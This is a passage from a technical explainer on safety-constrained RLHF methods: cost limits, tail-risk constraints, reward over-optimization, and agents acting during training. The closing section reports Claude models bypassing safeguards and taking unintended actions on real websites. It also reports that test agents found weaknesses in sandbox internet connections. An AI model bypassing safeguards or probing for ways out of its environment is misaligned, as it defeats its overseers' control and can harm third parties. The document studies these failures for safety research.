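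Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They also replaced the adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - \tau\big),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost. The "certificate" is a theorem about the policy that maximizes this expression. That policy must score at least as well as the best policy within the limit, which pays no penalty. Its excess cost times $\lambda$ therefore can't be more than its advantage in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, setting $\lambda = R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess below $\epsilon$. The theorem also allows rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, in which case the advantage can be $2R_{\max}$ and the penalty has to be twice as large as stated.

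Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment, and PPO doesn't find the exact maximum, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. They also state that the constraint applies to the average, not to each answer. Unlike HC-RLHF, the theorem doesn't account for how well a sample of prompts represents the rest.

The method did improve resistance to attack. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the language model trained with it gave 14 unsafe answers, compared with 98 from the Safe RLHF model. However, the new method's own cost model classified the answers, which favours a language model trained to satisfy it. Human judges saw a smaller difference over 1,172 prompts, finding the new method's answer less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455.

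The new cost model still makes mistakes. It classified 898 of the new language model's answers as safe, but experts judged 56 of them, about one in 16, unsafe. Neither the theorem nor a larger penalty would reduce the number of these mistakes.

### Limiting the worst answers

Several methods from 2026 replace the average limit. RAD, the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the whole range of costs with that of the starting model. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the starting model's answers stay below, and $Q_\pi(q)$ the same for the new model. RAD requires

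$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ can emphasize the most harmful answers and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

The integral counts only improvements and leaves out any part of the range where the new model is worse. With equal weights, lowering the cost of 95% of answers by 20 points gives a total of 19, which is enough to meet the paper's setting of $\kappa = 10$. The other 5% could become 1,000 points worse without changing that total, although the average cost would rise by 31. The proof that risk falls by at least $\kappa$ therefore requires that no part of the range gets worse, which the constraint doesn't enforce. Putting all the weight on the worst answers removes this particular loophole.

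In tests on a model of 3 billion parameters, the cost model rated 97% of answers safe when RAD put its weight on the tail and 92% when it used equal weights, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. On HarmBench, a set of attack prompts not used in training, an independent AI judge preferred the tail-weighted version in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this difference is weak evidence that the tail-weighted version is better.

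Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can also make it less safe. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse. Each example has a prompt and a safe reply, and its degradation $\Delta$ is the drop in the model's log-probability of that reply. They allow at most 5% of examples to have a $\Delta$ above 0.1, which corresponds to a drop in probability of about 10%.

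Training can't use a count directly, because a count doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a stricter condition that, at their main settings, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\,\max(0,\Delta_i) \;\le\; 0.05.$$

Every example with a $\Delta$ above 0.1 adds more than 1 to the sum, so fewer than 5% of examples can exceed that level. This still limits only an average, but improvements on easy examples can no longer cancel losses on hard ones. A filter similar to a control barrier function changes each training step as little as possible to keep the condition true. The condition can still fail by chance when batches are random. The method outperformed existing defences on three tasks with three models, even when half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

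*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint for each training example. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a refusal rate of 99.8% in the safety test, and 96.6% of its answers were harmless. It won only 45.0% of comparisons with the original model on general instructions. The constraints do not cover prompts outside the training set.

Developers can also apply a cost constraint without retraining. LARA, from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), has the model write several answers and picks the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$. It uses a small set of prompts to find the $\lambda$ at which the average cost meets the limit. This takes much less compute than training, but the limit again applies only to the average cost, and $\lambda$ may be wrong if users send different kinds of prompts.

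### Over-optimization and cautious scores

Training favors answers with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. As training continues, scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization. The KL penalty in RLHF limits over-optimization by keeping the model close to the starting model, whose answers resemble those the annotators compared.

A pessimistic reward estimate addresses the error more directly. A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 8 and 1, and another answer 5, 5 and 4. The first answer has the higher average (6 against 4.7), but training on the minimum favours the second (4 against 1), which all three models rate fairly well. For models that predict harm, the cautious choice is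 the highest estimate.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models protects only against errors on which the models disagree. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate long or confident answers, in which case even the lowest score is too high. HC-RLHF's bound doesn't help because it accounts for uncertainty from sampling prompts, not for errors in the scores. New labels for answers from the current language model can reveal shared errors, which is one reason Safe RLHF uses repeated rounds.

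### Models that act during training

All these methods allow the model to give harmful answers during training and then penalize them. This does little damage while the answers are only text in a test system, but an agent that visits websites or runs programs can cause harm as soon as it acts, and a later penalty doesn't undo that harm.

AI companies have responded by limiting what such agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company trains its most capable models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm. It also runs them in isolated environments and has its strongest models continually look for ways out. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet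 access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that models had taken unintended actions on real websites, which the company says had minimal impact.

The methods in this section could not replace these restrictions. An agent that did serious harm in one run out of 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a million training runs, and its average cost could still be well under the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without serious harm, and those runs need a safe environment. The result would apply only to the model tested, but every training update produces a new model. A cost model would also have to detect harm from a record of the agent's actions, which may not show what happened on someone else's computer.

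Work on safety constraints for language agents is at a much earlier stage than work on constraints for language models' answers. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) infers safety rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. Its agent broke fewer rules when danger zones moved, but the test was a simple text-based navigation game.

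Cutting off internet access works more like a shield. It blocks a whole class of actions, so nobody has to predict which of them are harmful, and it protects every run as long as the barrier holds, which is hard to ensure. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and that its own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

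Training constraints can still reduce how often an agent tries something harmful, so less depends on the barrier. To help decide whether to restore some access, developers could also run a held-out test of the finished model on offline copies of websites and compute an upper bound on how often it breaks a rule. The bound would hold for the real internet only to the extent that the copies behave like the original sites.
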